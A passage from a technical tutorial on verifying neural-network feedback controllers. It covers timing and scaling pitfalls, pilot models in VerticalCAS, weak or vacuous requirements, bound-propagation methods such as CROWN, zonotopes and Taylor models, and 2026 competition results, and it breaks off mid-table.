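The state now consists of the current x and the previous one. Trying solutions of the form x(k) = r^k gives r² − 1.2r + 1 = 0, which has the roots 0.6 ± 0.8i. Their modulus is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1, so the state oscillates for ever without growing or shrinking. If x starts at 1 and the first command is zero, it runs through 1.2, 0.44, −0.67, −1.25, −0.82, 0.26 and 1.13, completing a cycle about every seven steps. The proof that the loop settles is correct for the loop without delay but does not apply to this one. The claim that x stays between −1 and 1 also fails, since x reaches 1.2 at the first step.

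Weakening the controller by halving its output weights improves stability under the delay. The loop becomes x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5x(k−1), whose roots have modulus 0.71, so it settles. Without the delay, the weaker controller is slower, shrinking the state by 30% a step instead of 80%.

Descriptions of timing are easy to misread. In the cart-and-pole case, the controller is described as having "a latency" of 0.02 seconds, which could mean the time between two runs of the controller or the time from a measurement to the resulting command. In the two-neuron loop, which of these is meant determines whether the loop settles or oscillates for ever.

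### Input and output scaling

A network's raw output often has to be shifted or scaled to give the command. In the cart-on-a-spring case, one controller needs 10 subtracted from its output, while two others need theirs multiplied by 11. The unicycle's network needs 20 subtracted from both outputs. Forgetting to subtract 10 in the two-neuron loop would act like a constant push of 10, and the state would settle at 12.5. Forgetting the factor of 11 would leave a controller with an eleventh of its intended strength.

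Inputs need the same care. If a network was trained on climb rates in feet per minute, a plant model that computes −22.5 feet per second has to pass it −1,350. A tool cannot detect this kind of mistake, because the wrongly scaled loop is still a valid loop. In the docking case, the designers built the scaling into the network as extra linear layers, so nobody can leave it out.

### A pilot as part of the plant

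VerticalCAS only gives advice, so the pilot's response is part of the plant. After an ordinary advisory to climb, the competition version lets the pilot accelerate upwards at 1/4, 7/24 or 1/3 of g, the acceleration due to gravity. The requirement should hold for every sequence of choices. For tools that can't handle this, the organisers allow two simpler pilots, one who always picks the middle value and one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

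The aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and has to stay more than 100 feet above or below it. If its initial climb rate is −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach verify the system with the middle pilot and falsify it with the worst one. The calculation below starts at 129 feet and assumes the network issues an ordinary climb advisory every second. This assumption is consistent with the published verdicts for all four initial climb rates and both pilots.

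| Time | Height above intruder, middle pilot | Height above intruder, worst pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 129.0 ft | 129.0 ft |
| 1 s | 111.2 ft | 110.5 ft |
| 2 s | 102.8 ft | 100.1 ft |
| 3 s | 103.8 ft | 97.7 ft |

The two pilots' accelerations differ by only 4% of g, but that is enough to change the verdict. A proof for the middle pilot covers only one idealised person. The "worst" pilot may not be the worst possible, because a choice that brings the aircraft closer now could trigger a better advisory a second later. With three choices at each of ten steps, there are 59,049 possible sequences. In *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) developed a method for environments that can respond in more than one way and tested it on a variant of VerticalCAS.

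Another way to represent pilots is to allow a range of accelerations and widen it until the proof fails. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, did this with a new set of VerticalCAS networks. When the pilot accelerated at exactly 12.2 ft/s² in response to ordinary advisories, they could guarantee 390 feet of vertical separation when the paths crossed. With a tolerance of 5 ft/s² either way, the guarantee dropped to 101 feet, just above the limit, and with a tolerance of 6 ft/s² the proof failed.

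These pilots all respond immediately, but the proof also failed when the pilot could follow an advisory up to three seconds old. For example, the system advises a descent, but the pilot is still climbing and passes above the intruder. The system then reverses and advises a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. The cycle can repeat until the aircraft meet. Adding a rule against reversing more than once restored the proof.

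Delays of this length are realistic. The standard model for TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system on airliners, assumes that a pilot takes 2.5 seconds to respond when the system changes its advice, according to the *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* page. Many real pilots do worse. *What's Going On Up There?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports on radar data from nine million flight hours, in which pilots followed only 38% of the advisories. In 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Twelve seconds after the advisory, compliance was markedly better, but almost a third of responses were still incorrect. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal by air traffic controllers and pilots, puts the share who manoeuvred the opposite way at 34%. The full study, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), adds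 that some aircraft fly every day with TCAS out of service.

An advisory system cannot protect an aircraft if the pilot may always do the opposite of what it advises, so a worst-case proof has to assume some degree of compliance. The radar data suggest that this assumption often fails, and a safety claim that omits it is misleading. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) bounds the probability of a collision instead of ruling out collisions for all pilot behavior that the assumption allows.

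### The time horizon and the requirement

Under the cruise-control rule, the car must stay at least 10 + 1.4 × its own speed behind the car in front for five seconds after the car in front receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². The 10 is a fixed gap in metres, and the 1.4 is a time gap in seconds. All four tools in the 2026 competition verified the network.

A controller that never brakes would also pass. In the least favourable start, the gap is 79 metres, the car behind is travelling at 30.2 metres per second and the car in front at 32. If the controller always returns zero, the car behind covers about 151 metres in five seconds, while the braking car in front covers about 139. That leaves a gap of 67 metres, and the rule requires only 52. If the run continued, the car behind would break the rule after just under seven seconds and hit the car in front after about ten.

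So the theorem is true, but it does not show that the network brakes when it has to. After five seconds, the car in front is still moving at about 23 metres per second. A horizon that lasted until that car stops, about 16 seconds, would be more informative. The equations would also have to change, because they allow a braking car to slow past zero and drive backwards.

VerticalCAS has a different mismatch, because the competition case stops 15 seconds before the aircraft's paths cross. The hazard is a near collision, meaning two aircraft within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The case starts 25 seconds before the crossing and requires vertical separation at each of the next ten steps. A vertical gap of 97.7 feet with 22 seconds to go therefore violates the requirement but is not a near collision. A "verified" result does not show whether the aircraft are safely separated when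 their paths cross. The original proof checks separation at the crossing, and the follow-up continues beyond it because an intruder could end up flying alongside.

### Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

Assumptions can also remove the runs in which a controller fails. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of an automated car that has to stop for obstacles. In each control cycle, the model picks an obstacle position and discards the run if the car no longer has room to stop. This excludes obstacles that appear too close for any controller to avoid, but it also lets a controller that never brakes pass. As the car approaches an obstacle, the model discards the runs in which the obstacle stays where it is and keeps those in which it moves further away, so the car hits nothing in the runs that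 remain.

The two-neuron loop has the same problem if someone writes "for some disturbance" instead of "for every disturbance". If the network always returns zero, the next state is 1.2x + w. For every x between −1 and 1, some w no larger than 0.2 in size cancels the growth, so the useless network appears safe.

Assumptions can also be too restrictive. If the model permits only braking, any controller passes, so the proof gives no information about the controller. In the extreme case, no run satisfies the assumptions, and every requirement holds trivially. This happens, for example, when someone enters a starting range "from 1 to −1", which is an empty set.

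Selvaraj and colleagues prove conditions that rule out both errors. The conditions relate the assumptions to the loop invariant, a property that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. Two easier checks catch many of these errors. The engineer can simulate at least one run that satisfies every assumption and in which the controller must act to prevent a failure. The engineer can also replace the network with an obviously bad controller, such as one that always returns zero, and confirm that the proof fails.

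### The record of assumptions

A claim that a controller is "verified" should come with a record of everything the theorem assumes. For the cruise-control case it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Network | The exact file, with five layers of 20 neurons |
| State | Position, speed and acceleration of both cars |
| Equations | Delayed response to commands, drag coefficient 0.0001, no allowance for model error |
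| Starting set | Front car at 90–110 m and 32–32.2 m/s, rear car at 10–11 m and 30–30.2 m/s, both accelerations zero |
| Disturbances | None; the front car's command is exactly −2 m/s² |
| Sensor error | None |
| Timing | New command every 0.1 s, constant in between, no delay |
| Scaling | None stated |
| Horizon | 5 s |
| Requirement | Distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed |
| Bad controllers tried | Always zero: passes. Always accelerate at 2 m/s²: fails |

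The "none" entries matter as much as the numbers because they show which real influences the proof leaves out. The last row shows that the requirement is weak. For immrax's proof of the same case, the timing entry would have to be "continuous feedback".

Competition entrants still get this information from a plain text description, along with separate files for the plant and the network. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a single machine-readable file that specifies the feedback connection, the control period and the requirement. All tools could then load the same problem, and people could spot a difference like the one over the pendulum before comparing verdicts.

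## Bounding what the network can output

A tool has to bound the states the loop can reach after one control period, starting from anywhere in a given region. The two-neuron loop is a good test because the exact answer is already known from algebra. For x between −1 and 1, the next state is 0.2x, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. Sound methods that cannot use this simplification return bounds ranging from ±2.2 to ±0.2, depending on how much of the relationship between state and command they preserve.

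### Intervals

The crude tool mentioned earlier uses interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network one operation at a time. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) both lie between 0 and 1, so their difference u lies between −1 and 1. Adding the range of 1.2x gives the tool's bound of ±2.2.

The range for u is exactly right, since u = −x, so the error comes from the final addition. A next state of 2.2 would need x = 1 to make 1.2x = 1.2 and x = −1 to make u = 1, which is impossible. An interval gives the smallest and largest values of a quantity but not the states that produce them. Losing that information is especially harmful in a feedback loop, because a controller stabilises the plant by making the command depend on the state.

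Cutting the region into pieces tightens the bound, but slowly. With pieces of width w, the bound is ±(0.2 + w), so reaching ±0.21 takes 200 pieces. Agate, an early prototype in the 2026 results of Ladner and colleagues, combines intervals with splitting. It proved 85 of the 139 true statements in the set of questions about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Three of those proofs took 38, 51 and 97 seconds, while α,β-CROWN, the competition's winner, needed about 1.6 seconds for each.

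### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation preserves the link by enclosing each neuron between two lines instead of two numbers. Let z be the neuron's input, and suppose it ranges from ℓ to h. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the lines for ReLU(z) in three cases:

| Range of z | Lower line | Upper line |
|---|---|---|
| h ≤ 0 (always off) | 0 | 0 |
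| ℓ ≥ 0 (always on) | z | z |
| ℓ < 0 < h (unstable) | αz, for any α from 0 to 1 | h(z − ℓ)/(h − ℓ) |

The lines are exact unless the neuron is unstable. If it is, the upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope that the tool can set.

Both neurons of the two-neuron loop are unstable, with ℓ = −1 and h = 1, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. Choosing α = 0.5 gives

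0.5x ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ 0.5x + 0.5

−0.5x ≤ ReLU(−x) ≤ −0.5x + 0.5

ReLU(x) enters the command with a minus sign, so the upper bound on u combines the lower line of ReLU(x) with the upper line of ReLU(−x). The result is u ≤ −x + 0.5, and in the same way u ≥ −x − 0.5. Adding 1.2x gives

0.2x − 0.5 ≤ next state ≤ 0.2x + 0.5

which lies between −0.7 and 0.7. This proves that x stays between −1 and 1, which the interval bound could not do.

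For the command alone, these lines give looser bounds than intervals. The upper line −x + 0.5 reaches 1.5 at x = −1, while the interval calculation correctly gave 1. The lines help only because the calculation continues to the next state, where most of the x terms cancel.

### Backwards through the layers

Deeper networks need the same substitution at each layer. The standard procedure, CROWN, starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron by its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. It then writes the inputs of those neurons as weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons and repeats the replacement. When only the state x is left, the bound has the form a·x + b. Its maximum over a box is easy to find, because each coordinate is at its upper limit if its coefficient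 is positive and at its lower limit otherwise. According to Li and colleagues, the pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training.

Before it can draw the lines for a neuron, the tool needs the range of that neuron's input. It can run the same backward calculation from that neuron, which is accurate, or use intervals, which are cheap. Suppose an engineer adds the two capping neurons introduced earlier:

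capped command = ReLU(u + 1) − ReLU(u − 1) − 1

If the tool uses the correct range for u, from −1 to 1, the first new neuron is always on and the second always off. The cap then adds no error, and the bound on the next state stays at ±0.7. If the tool uses the looser range from −1.5 to 1.5, both new neurons are unstable. Their best lines give

capped command ≤ (5/6)u + 1/4

Substituting u ≤ −x + 0.5 and adding 1.2x gives an upper bound of (11/30)x + 2/3 on the next state, and this bound reaches 1.03 at x = 1. The proof that x stays between −1 and 1 now fails, although the cap never changes the command. Tools often compute the range of each neuron in more than one way and keep the tighter result.

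### Adjustable slopes

The slope α does not have to be 0.5, because every value from 0 to 1 gives a sound bound. The method α-CROWN treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them step by step with gradients, much as training adjusts weights. With slope α for ReLU(x), the upper bound for the two-neuron loop is

next state ≤ (0.7 − α)x + 0.5

and its largest value between −1 and 1 is 0.5 + |0.7 − α|:

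| Slope α | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound on next state | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The best slope, 0.7, makes the x terms cancel. By symmetry, the slope for ReLU(−x) does the same for the lower bound, so the next state lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The best slope depends on what the tool is bounding. For the command alone, the bound is 1 + α, so the best slope is 0. Tools therefore optimise the slopes separately for each bound.

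No choice of slope gives a bound below 0.5 here. At x = 0 both neurons actually return 0, but the upper line allows ReLU(−x) to be 0.5 while ReLU(x) stays at 0. A linear programming solver, which finds the best value that a set of linear inequalities allows, would also return 0.5. Akinwande and colleagues describe α-CROWN's bounds as generally competitive with those from such solvers, with the advantage that graphics processors (GPUs) can compute them efficiently.

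### Splitting the region

Splitting the interval at zero removes the remaining error because neither neuron is unstable on either half. These two pieces give the exact answer, whereas interval bounds needed 200 pieces to come within 0.01 of it.

Branch and bound repeats such cuts only in the parts of the region that need them. The tool starts with a list containing one box, the whole region. It repeatedly takes a box from the list and bounds the requirement on it. If the bound proves the requirement, the tool discards the box. If it finds a counterexample, it stops and returns "falsified". Otherwise it cuts the box in two and adds both halves to the list. It returns "verified" when the list is empty and "unknown" if it runs out of time first.

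The number of boxes the tool needs depends on which dimension it cuts. The simplest rule cuts the longest side. A better rule uses the linear bound a·x + b the tool has just computed and cuts the dimension with the largest product of |coefficient| and width. For example, suppose a box of pendulum states is 0.2 wide in angle and 0.1 wide in velocity, and the coefficients are 0.5 and 3. The products are 0.1 and 0.3, so the tool cuts the velocity, even though that side is shorter. Li and colleagues usually prefer this rule but note that it does not always help.

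The linear bound can also prove a requirement for part of a box. If the next state must stay below 0.6, the bound 0.2x + 0.5 proves this for every x below 0.5. Only the states from 0.5 to 1 need more work, and both neurons are stable in that range. α,β-CROWN includes a technique of this kind called Clip-and-Verify. Kaulen and colleagues report that it cut both the problem size and the running time by more than half in proofs about Lyapunov functions.

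GPUs suit branch and bound because every box needs the same arithmetic with different numbers. α,β-CROWN can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, but the number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. If each dimension is split into ten parts, handling 10,000 boxes at a time saves as much time as removing four dimensions. This helps a great deal with a pendulum but much less with a quadrotor, which has 12 dimensions.

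### Splitting neurons

Splitting the input region works well for controllers because they have few inputs. Image networks have thousands, so tools usually split neurons instead. They treat an unstable neuron's "on" and "off" states as separate cases, so that the neuron can be represented exactly in each. The tool PyRAT splits inputs on small networks and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

A neuron split can make the bound worse if the tool ignores the condition that comes with it. Take the case in which the first neuron of the two-neuron loop is on. Then ReLU(x) = x, and the upper bound becomes

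next state ≤ −0.3x + 0.5

Over the whole range from −1 to 1, this reaches 0.8 at x = −1, which is higher than the 0.5 obtained without splitting. But x = −1 does not belong to this case, because the neuron is on only when x ≥ 0. β-CROWN uses the condition by adding a term βx to the bound, where β is any number of at least zero. In this case x is never negative, so the extra term can only raise the bound and the result stays sound:

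next state ≤ (β − 0.3)x + 0.5

With β = 0.3 the maximum is 0.5 again. Splitting the second neuron as well gives 0.2. The tool adjusts α and β together by gradient steps.

In this example, shrinking the interval to x ≥ 0 would have the same effect. In a deeper network, the states that switch a given neuron on rarely form a box, so the tool needs the β term to use the condition. To choose a neuron, α,β-CROWN ranks the candidates with a quick estimate, then computes bounds for a short list and picks the neuron that improves the bounds most.

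### Search, bound, then split

Most tools first search for a counterexample, a state in the region that violates the requirement. They start from many states, follow the gradient towards a violation and move any state that leaves the region back inside. Finding a counterexample disproves the requirement. If the search fails, the tool computes one set of bounds for the whole region, which may be enough to prove the requirement. If it isn't, the tool splits the region into smaller boxes and keeps searching for counterexamples there, where they can be easier to find.

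SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, used only the first two stages in the 2026 competition. It searches for a counterexample, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds. On the 186 ACAS Xu questions, it found 38 of the 47 violations but proved only 54 of the 139 true statements.

SuperSimple falls further behind on questions that cover a whole state space. In one set of 12 networks, each combines a plant, its controller and a function meant to certify safety. SuperSimple found all six violations but proved none of the six true statements, while α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck settled all 12. By contrast, SuperSimple answered 149 of 150 questions about networks that classify malware. Questions about controllers cover wide regions, so an engineer should expect to need splitting.

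### SMT and mixed-integer programming

Some methods, such as satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, aim for an exact answer from the start. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. The engineer uses it to check whether any state in the region violates the requirement, and if the solver shows that none does, the requirement holds. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) describes Reluplex, an early solver for ReLU networks. Reluplex represents the input and output of each ReLU by separate variables, solves the linear conditions, and then repairs pairs that break the ReLU rule.

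The original ACAS Xu proofs took seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes each. NeuralSAT, which combines SMT-style search with bounds on the neurons, answered 183.

Mixed-integer programming describes each neuron with a switch δ that is either 0 or 1. For y = ReLU(z), the conditions are

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ)

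where M is a number at least as large as any value of |z|. If δ = 0, they force y = z, and if δ = 1, they force y = 0. A solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two conditions then gives y ≤ (z + M)/2. With M = 1, this is the upper line 0.5z + 0.5 from the linear relaxation, and the solver's first bound on the next state of the two-neuron loop is 0.5. With a careless M = 10, the first bound is 5. The solver reaches 0.2 in both cases once it tries the switch settings, but loose values of M mean more settings to try in a large network. α,β-CROWN therefore computes tight ranges for the neurons before it passes a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

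The encoding is exact only for piecewise-linear activations, such as ReLU. Akinwande and colleagues compared their tool, CLIPPER, with two mixed-integer tools on 12 closed-loop cases. CLIPPER combines linear relaxation with splitting and accepts all 12, while the restriction on activations limits the mixed-integer tools to four. On the unicycle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds and the others took 3,941 and 16,348 seconds. These times cover both the network and the plant, so they do not isolate the time spent on the switches.

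### Zonotopes, star sets and semidefinite relaxations

A zonotope is a set described by a centre plus several fixed directions, each multiplied by its own unknown between −1 and 1. For the two-neuron loop, the state is the first unknown, x = e₁. Each ReLU becomes the line halfway between its two bounds plus a new unknown for the error:

ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₂

ReLU(−x) = −0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e₃

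The next state is then 0.2e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃, which lies between −0.7 and 0.7. Linear relaxation with slopes of 0.5 gives the same result, but this calculation runs forwards and produces a set of possible outputs, which is convenient for a tool that has to take further steps.

A star set also allows linear inequalities between the unknowns, so it can represent both lower limits of a ReLU, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, together with the upper line. This tightens the bound to ±0.5. In exact mode, the tool splits the set in two whenever a neuron is unstable, which tightens the bound to ±0.2. Each bound requires solving a linear program, and in exact mode the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

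Semidefinite relaxations write y = ReLU(z) as y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. They then replace each product of two variables with a new variable and require the matrix of products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that actual products always meet. The basic version gives ±0.5 for the two-neuron loop. In larger networks it can give tighter bounds than methods that treat neurons one at a time, because it relates neurons to one another. But a network with 300 neurons has about 45,000 such products. Li and colleagues say that these methods typically scale poorly, and the descriptions of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition don't mention using one.

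| Method | Next state of two-neuron loop | Main cost | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | ±2.2 | One forward pass | Nearly all |
| Zonotopes | ±0.7 | One forward pass with larger data | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh |
| Linear relaxation, slopes 0.5 | ±0.7 | One backward pass per bound | Any that two lines can enclose |
| Linear relaxation, best slopes | ±0.5 | Repeated backward passes | The same |
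| Approximate star sets | ±0.5 | Linear programs | ReLU, others by enclosure |
| Basic semidefinite relaxation | ±0.5 | Table of all products | ReLU, polynomials |
| SMT, mixed-integer, exact star sets | ±0.2 | Exponential in the worst case | Mostly ReLU; some SMT solvers accept exponentials and cosines |

Splitting can bring any of the looser methods closer to the exact answer, so speed often matters more than the tightness of a single bound, as the 2026 ACAS Xu results show. The last column gives each tool's time on one proof that all six completed.

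| Tool | Main method | Proofs, of 139 | Violations, of 47 | One proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation | 139 | 47 | 2.1 s |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes | 139 | 47 | 1.8 s |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 137 | 47 | 5.5 s |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with bounds | 139 | 44 | 11.7 s |
| nnenum | Star sets | 139 | 44 | 17.3 s |
| NNV | Star sets | 130 | 47 | 28.0 s |

The comparison partly reflects hardware, because nnenum ran on a machine without a GPU and NNV did most of its work on the CPU. The ranking also depends on the set of questions. PyRAT answered every ACAS Xu question but proved none of the 68 true statements in the drone stability questions mentioned earlier.

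### The plant in the same calculation

The backward calculation can also handle expressions that aren't neural networks. Li and colleagues describe the input to α,β-CROWN as a computation graph, which breaks a formula into elementary steps such as additions, products, ReLUs and sines. If the tool can enclose each step between two linear functions, it can bound the whole formula. The engineer can therefore enter the formula for the next state as a single expression that includes the network.

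Chords and tangents can bound a sine. Between 0 and π the curve bends downwards, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above it. Between −π and 0 it bends upwards, so the chord lies above and the tangent below. A range that includes zero requires a more careful choice of lines. The same method works for tanh and the sigmoid, which also switch from bending upwards to bending downwards at zero.

Suppose the plant of the two-neuron loop becomes

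next state = x + 0.2 sin x + u

For x between 0 and 1, the network again gives u = −x. Bounding plant and network separately puts x + 0.2 sin x between 0 and 1.168 and u between −1 and 0, so the bounds on the next state are −1 and 1.168. In the joint calculation, x and u cancel before the tool substitutes their ranges, which leaves 0.2 sin x. On this interval, sin x lies above its chord, 0.841x, and below its tangent at x = 1, 0.540x + 0.301. The next state therefore lies between 0 and 0.168, which is its exact range. A tangent at x = 0 would raise the upper limit to 0.2, so the tangent point is another setting that a tool can adjust.

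Products appear when, for example, a car's forward motion depends on its speed v times the cosine c of its heading. If v lies between 1 and 2 and c between 0.8 and 1, then (v − 1)(c − 0.8) cannot be negative. Multiplying out gives

vc ≥ 0.8v + c − 0.8

The other combinations of limits give a second lower bound and two upper bounds. The four bounds together are called the McCormick envelope. At v = 1.5 and c = 0.9, where the true product is 1.35, the envelope bounds the product between 1.3 and 1.4. Interval arithmetic gives a single range of 0.8 to 2 for the whole box.

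Breaking a formula into many small steps is slow because each step needs its own lines. CLIPPER can instead enclose a term such as v cos(heading) as a whole. It stores lower and upper limits for the term on a grid, chooses a slope, and shifts a plane with that slope until it lies below all the lower limits, then does the same from above. Akinwande and colleagues tested both approaches on the unicycle without any splitting. After 15 control steps, breaking up the formula gave a set with less than a third of the volume, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. The faster method leaves time for more splitting, so it can still be the better choice despite its looser bound.

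Tools differ widely in how well they handle such formulas. The graphs in the VNN-COMP power-grid questions contain sines, cosines and squares as well as the network. α,β-CROWN answered 68 of these questions, NeuralSAT 48, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19.

An engineer can avoid the sines by training a second ReLU network to imitate the plant. The drone stability questions are written with such a network, so a tool that supports only ReLU can read them. The proof then applies to the imitation, and to extend it to the original equations, the engineer also has to bound the imitation's error and include it as a disturbance.

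## Following the loop forward in time

A bound on one step becomes a proof about a whole run when a tool chains many steps together. In each control period, the tool goes through the same cycle:

1. It encloses the network's output over the current set of states.
2. It holds that command constant and encloses the plant's motion until the controller runs again.
3. It checks the requirement against every state the plant can pass through on the way.
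4. It encloses the states at the end of the period in a new set and starts again from there.

Engineers call the resulting chain of sets a flowpipe, because on a plot against time it looks like a tube around the simulated runs. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the standard argument that a flowpipe never misses a reachable state. The first set is the starting set. If the set at one step contains every state the loop can be in at that step, the next set contains every state it can be in at the following step, because enlarging a set can only add successors. However, the flowpipe can become far too wide.

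When a network picks from a list of commands, such as the advisories in VerticalCAS, the current set may contain states with different commands, and the tool then has to follow each command. CROWN-Reach avoids this by checking at every step that only one command is possible.

### Why error accumulates

In the two-neuron loop, ten steps of interval arithmetic multiply the radius of the set (half its width) by 2.2^10, or about 2,700. Linear relaxation with slopes of 0.5 and no splitting multiplies it by 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The true factor is 0.2^10, or about 0.0000001, so the linear relaxation bound is more than 250,000 times too large, but it is small enough to prove that the state ends up near zero.

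The most important factor is whether the multiplier per step is above or below one. If the plant were 1.6x + u, the real loop would shrink the state by 40% a step. The same relaxation would give a multiplier of 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the computed set would grow without limit. Splitting at zero would restore the exact multiplier of 0.6.

Error can also accumulate when the bounds on the network are exact. The delayed loop with the weaker controller obeys

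x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − 0.5x(k−1)

and settles. Its state is a pair, the current x and the previous one. Suppose both start between −1 and 1, and a tool encloses the pair in a box after every step. The middle column shows the resulting bounds on x. For the last column, the tool instead writes each new x as a formula in the two starting numbers and inserts their ranges only at the end.

| Step | Box at every step | Formula in the starting state |
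|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.7 | ±1.7 |
| 2 | ±2.54 | ±1.54 |
| 3 | ±3.90 | ±0.998 |
| 4 | ±5.95 | ±0.43 |
| 10 | ±75.5 | ±0.04 |

At step 1, x can reach 1.7 only if the previous x was 1. The box doesn't preserve this constraint, so it also allows 1.7 together with −1, which produces the 2.54 at step 2. The formula for step 2 is 0.94x(0) − 0.6x(−1), in which the contributions of x(0) have partly cancelled. Engineers call the growth in the middle column the wrapping effect. To avoid it, a tool has to track how the state depends on the starting state at each step.

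### Taylor models

For a nonlinear plant, the formula in the starting state is no longer a simple weighted sum. A Taylor model approximates it by a polynomial and adds an interval, the remainder, that is certain to contain the error. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rules for calculating with such pairs. To add two Taylor models, the tool adds the polynomials and the remainders. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials, and the new remainder is

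range(p₁) × I₂ + range(p₂) × I₁ + I₁ × I₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the polynomials and I₁ and I₂ the remainders.

For example, let s be a starting value between −1 and 1, and let two later quantities be 1 + 0.5s and 1 − 0.5s, each with a remainder of ±0.01. Their product is 1 − 0.25s² with a remainder of ±0.0301, so it lies between 0.72 and 1.03. Interval arithmetic ignores that both quantities depend on the same s and gives a range of 0.24 to 2.28.

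For the two-neuron loop, linear relaxation gives u = −x ± 0.5. The tool can substitute the Taylor model of x into this expression, which makes the command a polynomial in the starting state too. CROWN-Reach combines CROWN's linear bounds with Taylor models of the plant in this way.

The remainder is only an interval, so it suffers from the wrapping effect. When the remainder becomes too large, Le and colleagues use shrink wrapping, which enlarges the polynomial part slightly so that it absorbs the remainder.

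Their own controllers contain no network. In each control period, the computer takes a few gradient descent steps towards a good sequence of commands, and the tool follows those steps as if they were part of the plant. For a cart and pole, the numerator of a single gradient entry has more than 31,000 terms, so a small network that imitates such an optimiser may be easier to analyse than the optimiser itself.

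### Polynomial zonotopes

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope is a weighted sum of unknowns, so its sides are always straight. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the unknowns. For example,

x = α, y = α² + 0.1β

describes a curved strip 0.2 high, where α and β each range from −1 to 1. The smallest box around it has six times the area. The unknown α appears in both coordinates and so records how they depend on each other, while β is independent error. Sums and products of such sets are exact, although a tool has to simplify them from time to time to keep the number of terms manageable.

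Sines, sigmoids and fractions still need a polynomial approximation, usually a Taylor expansion around the middle of the set. This works well for narrow sets but can fail completely for wide ones. Xie and Alanwar give the example of 1/(1 + 25x²), which stays between 0 and 1 for x between −1 and 1. Its degree-10 Taylor polynomial around zero is about −9.4 million at x = 1, and a higher degree makes the error larger. Expansions of tanh around zero break down in the same way once the input exceeds π/2, or about 1.57.

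Xie and Alanwar instead use Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the whole interval rather than its centre. At the same degree, their enclosure of the example function is 1.3 times as wide as the true range, while the Taylor enclosure is 30 million times as wide. They report that the change let them prove some closed-loop requirements whose result had been unknown. The change makes no difference when the equations contain only sums and products. The two versions gave identical results in 280 paired runs on two such plants.

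### Motion between control steps

Sets of states computed only at the sampling instants do not cover what the plant does in between. To cover this motion, a tool picks a candidate box of states and proves that the plant cannot leave it before the controller runs again.

Suppose the pendulum is at rest at 1 radian with the motor off, and the tool starts with the guess that during the next 0.05 time units the angle stays between 1 and 1.01 and the velocity between 0 and 0.1. Inside this box, the velocity is at most 0.1, so the angle rises by at most 0.005. The acceleration 2 sin θ is at most 1.694, so the velocity rises by at most 0.085. To leave the box, the pendulum would first have to reach the upper limit of the angle or velocity range. Both increases are too small for that, so the guess is correct. If the check fails, the tool tries a larger box or a shorter time step. The box is crude,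 but the tool can use it to bound the remainder of a more accurate expansion in time.

Some proofs skip this step. Xie and Alanwar prove statements about a formula that calculates the state at each sampling instant from the state at the previous one. They note that a proof about the continuous plant also needs a bound on the formula's error and an enclosure of the motion between sampling instants.

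Proving that the system reaches a set requires checking only a single instant, rather than the whole tube as for avoidance. In simulations, the competition's unicycle, a simplified car, enters its target box only at the very end of its ten seconds. JuliaReach therefore evaluates its Taylor model at exactly t = 10 instead of over the last time interval, which gives a smaller set.

### What four tools proved in 2026

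The 2026 competition provides the best direct comparison of these methods. Sasaki and colleagues report how four tools handled 12 test cases, all on the same 64-core server. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes throughout. CROWN-Reach combines linear relaxation with Taylor models, and JuliaReach combines zonotopes for the network with Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, is not in the table because it supports only continuous feedback. A time in the table means the tool verified the requirement, and "pieces" are the boxes into which it split the starting set.

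| Test case | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
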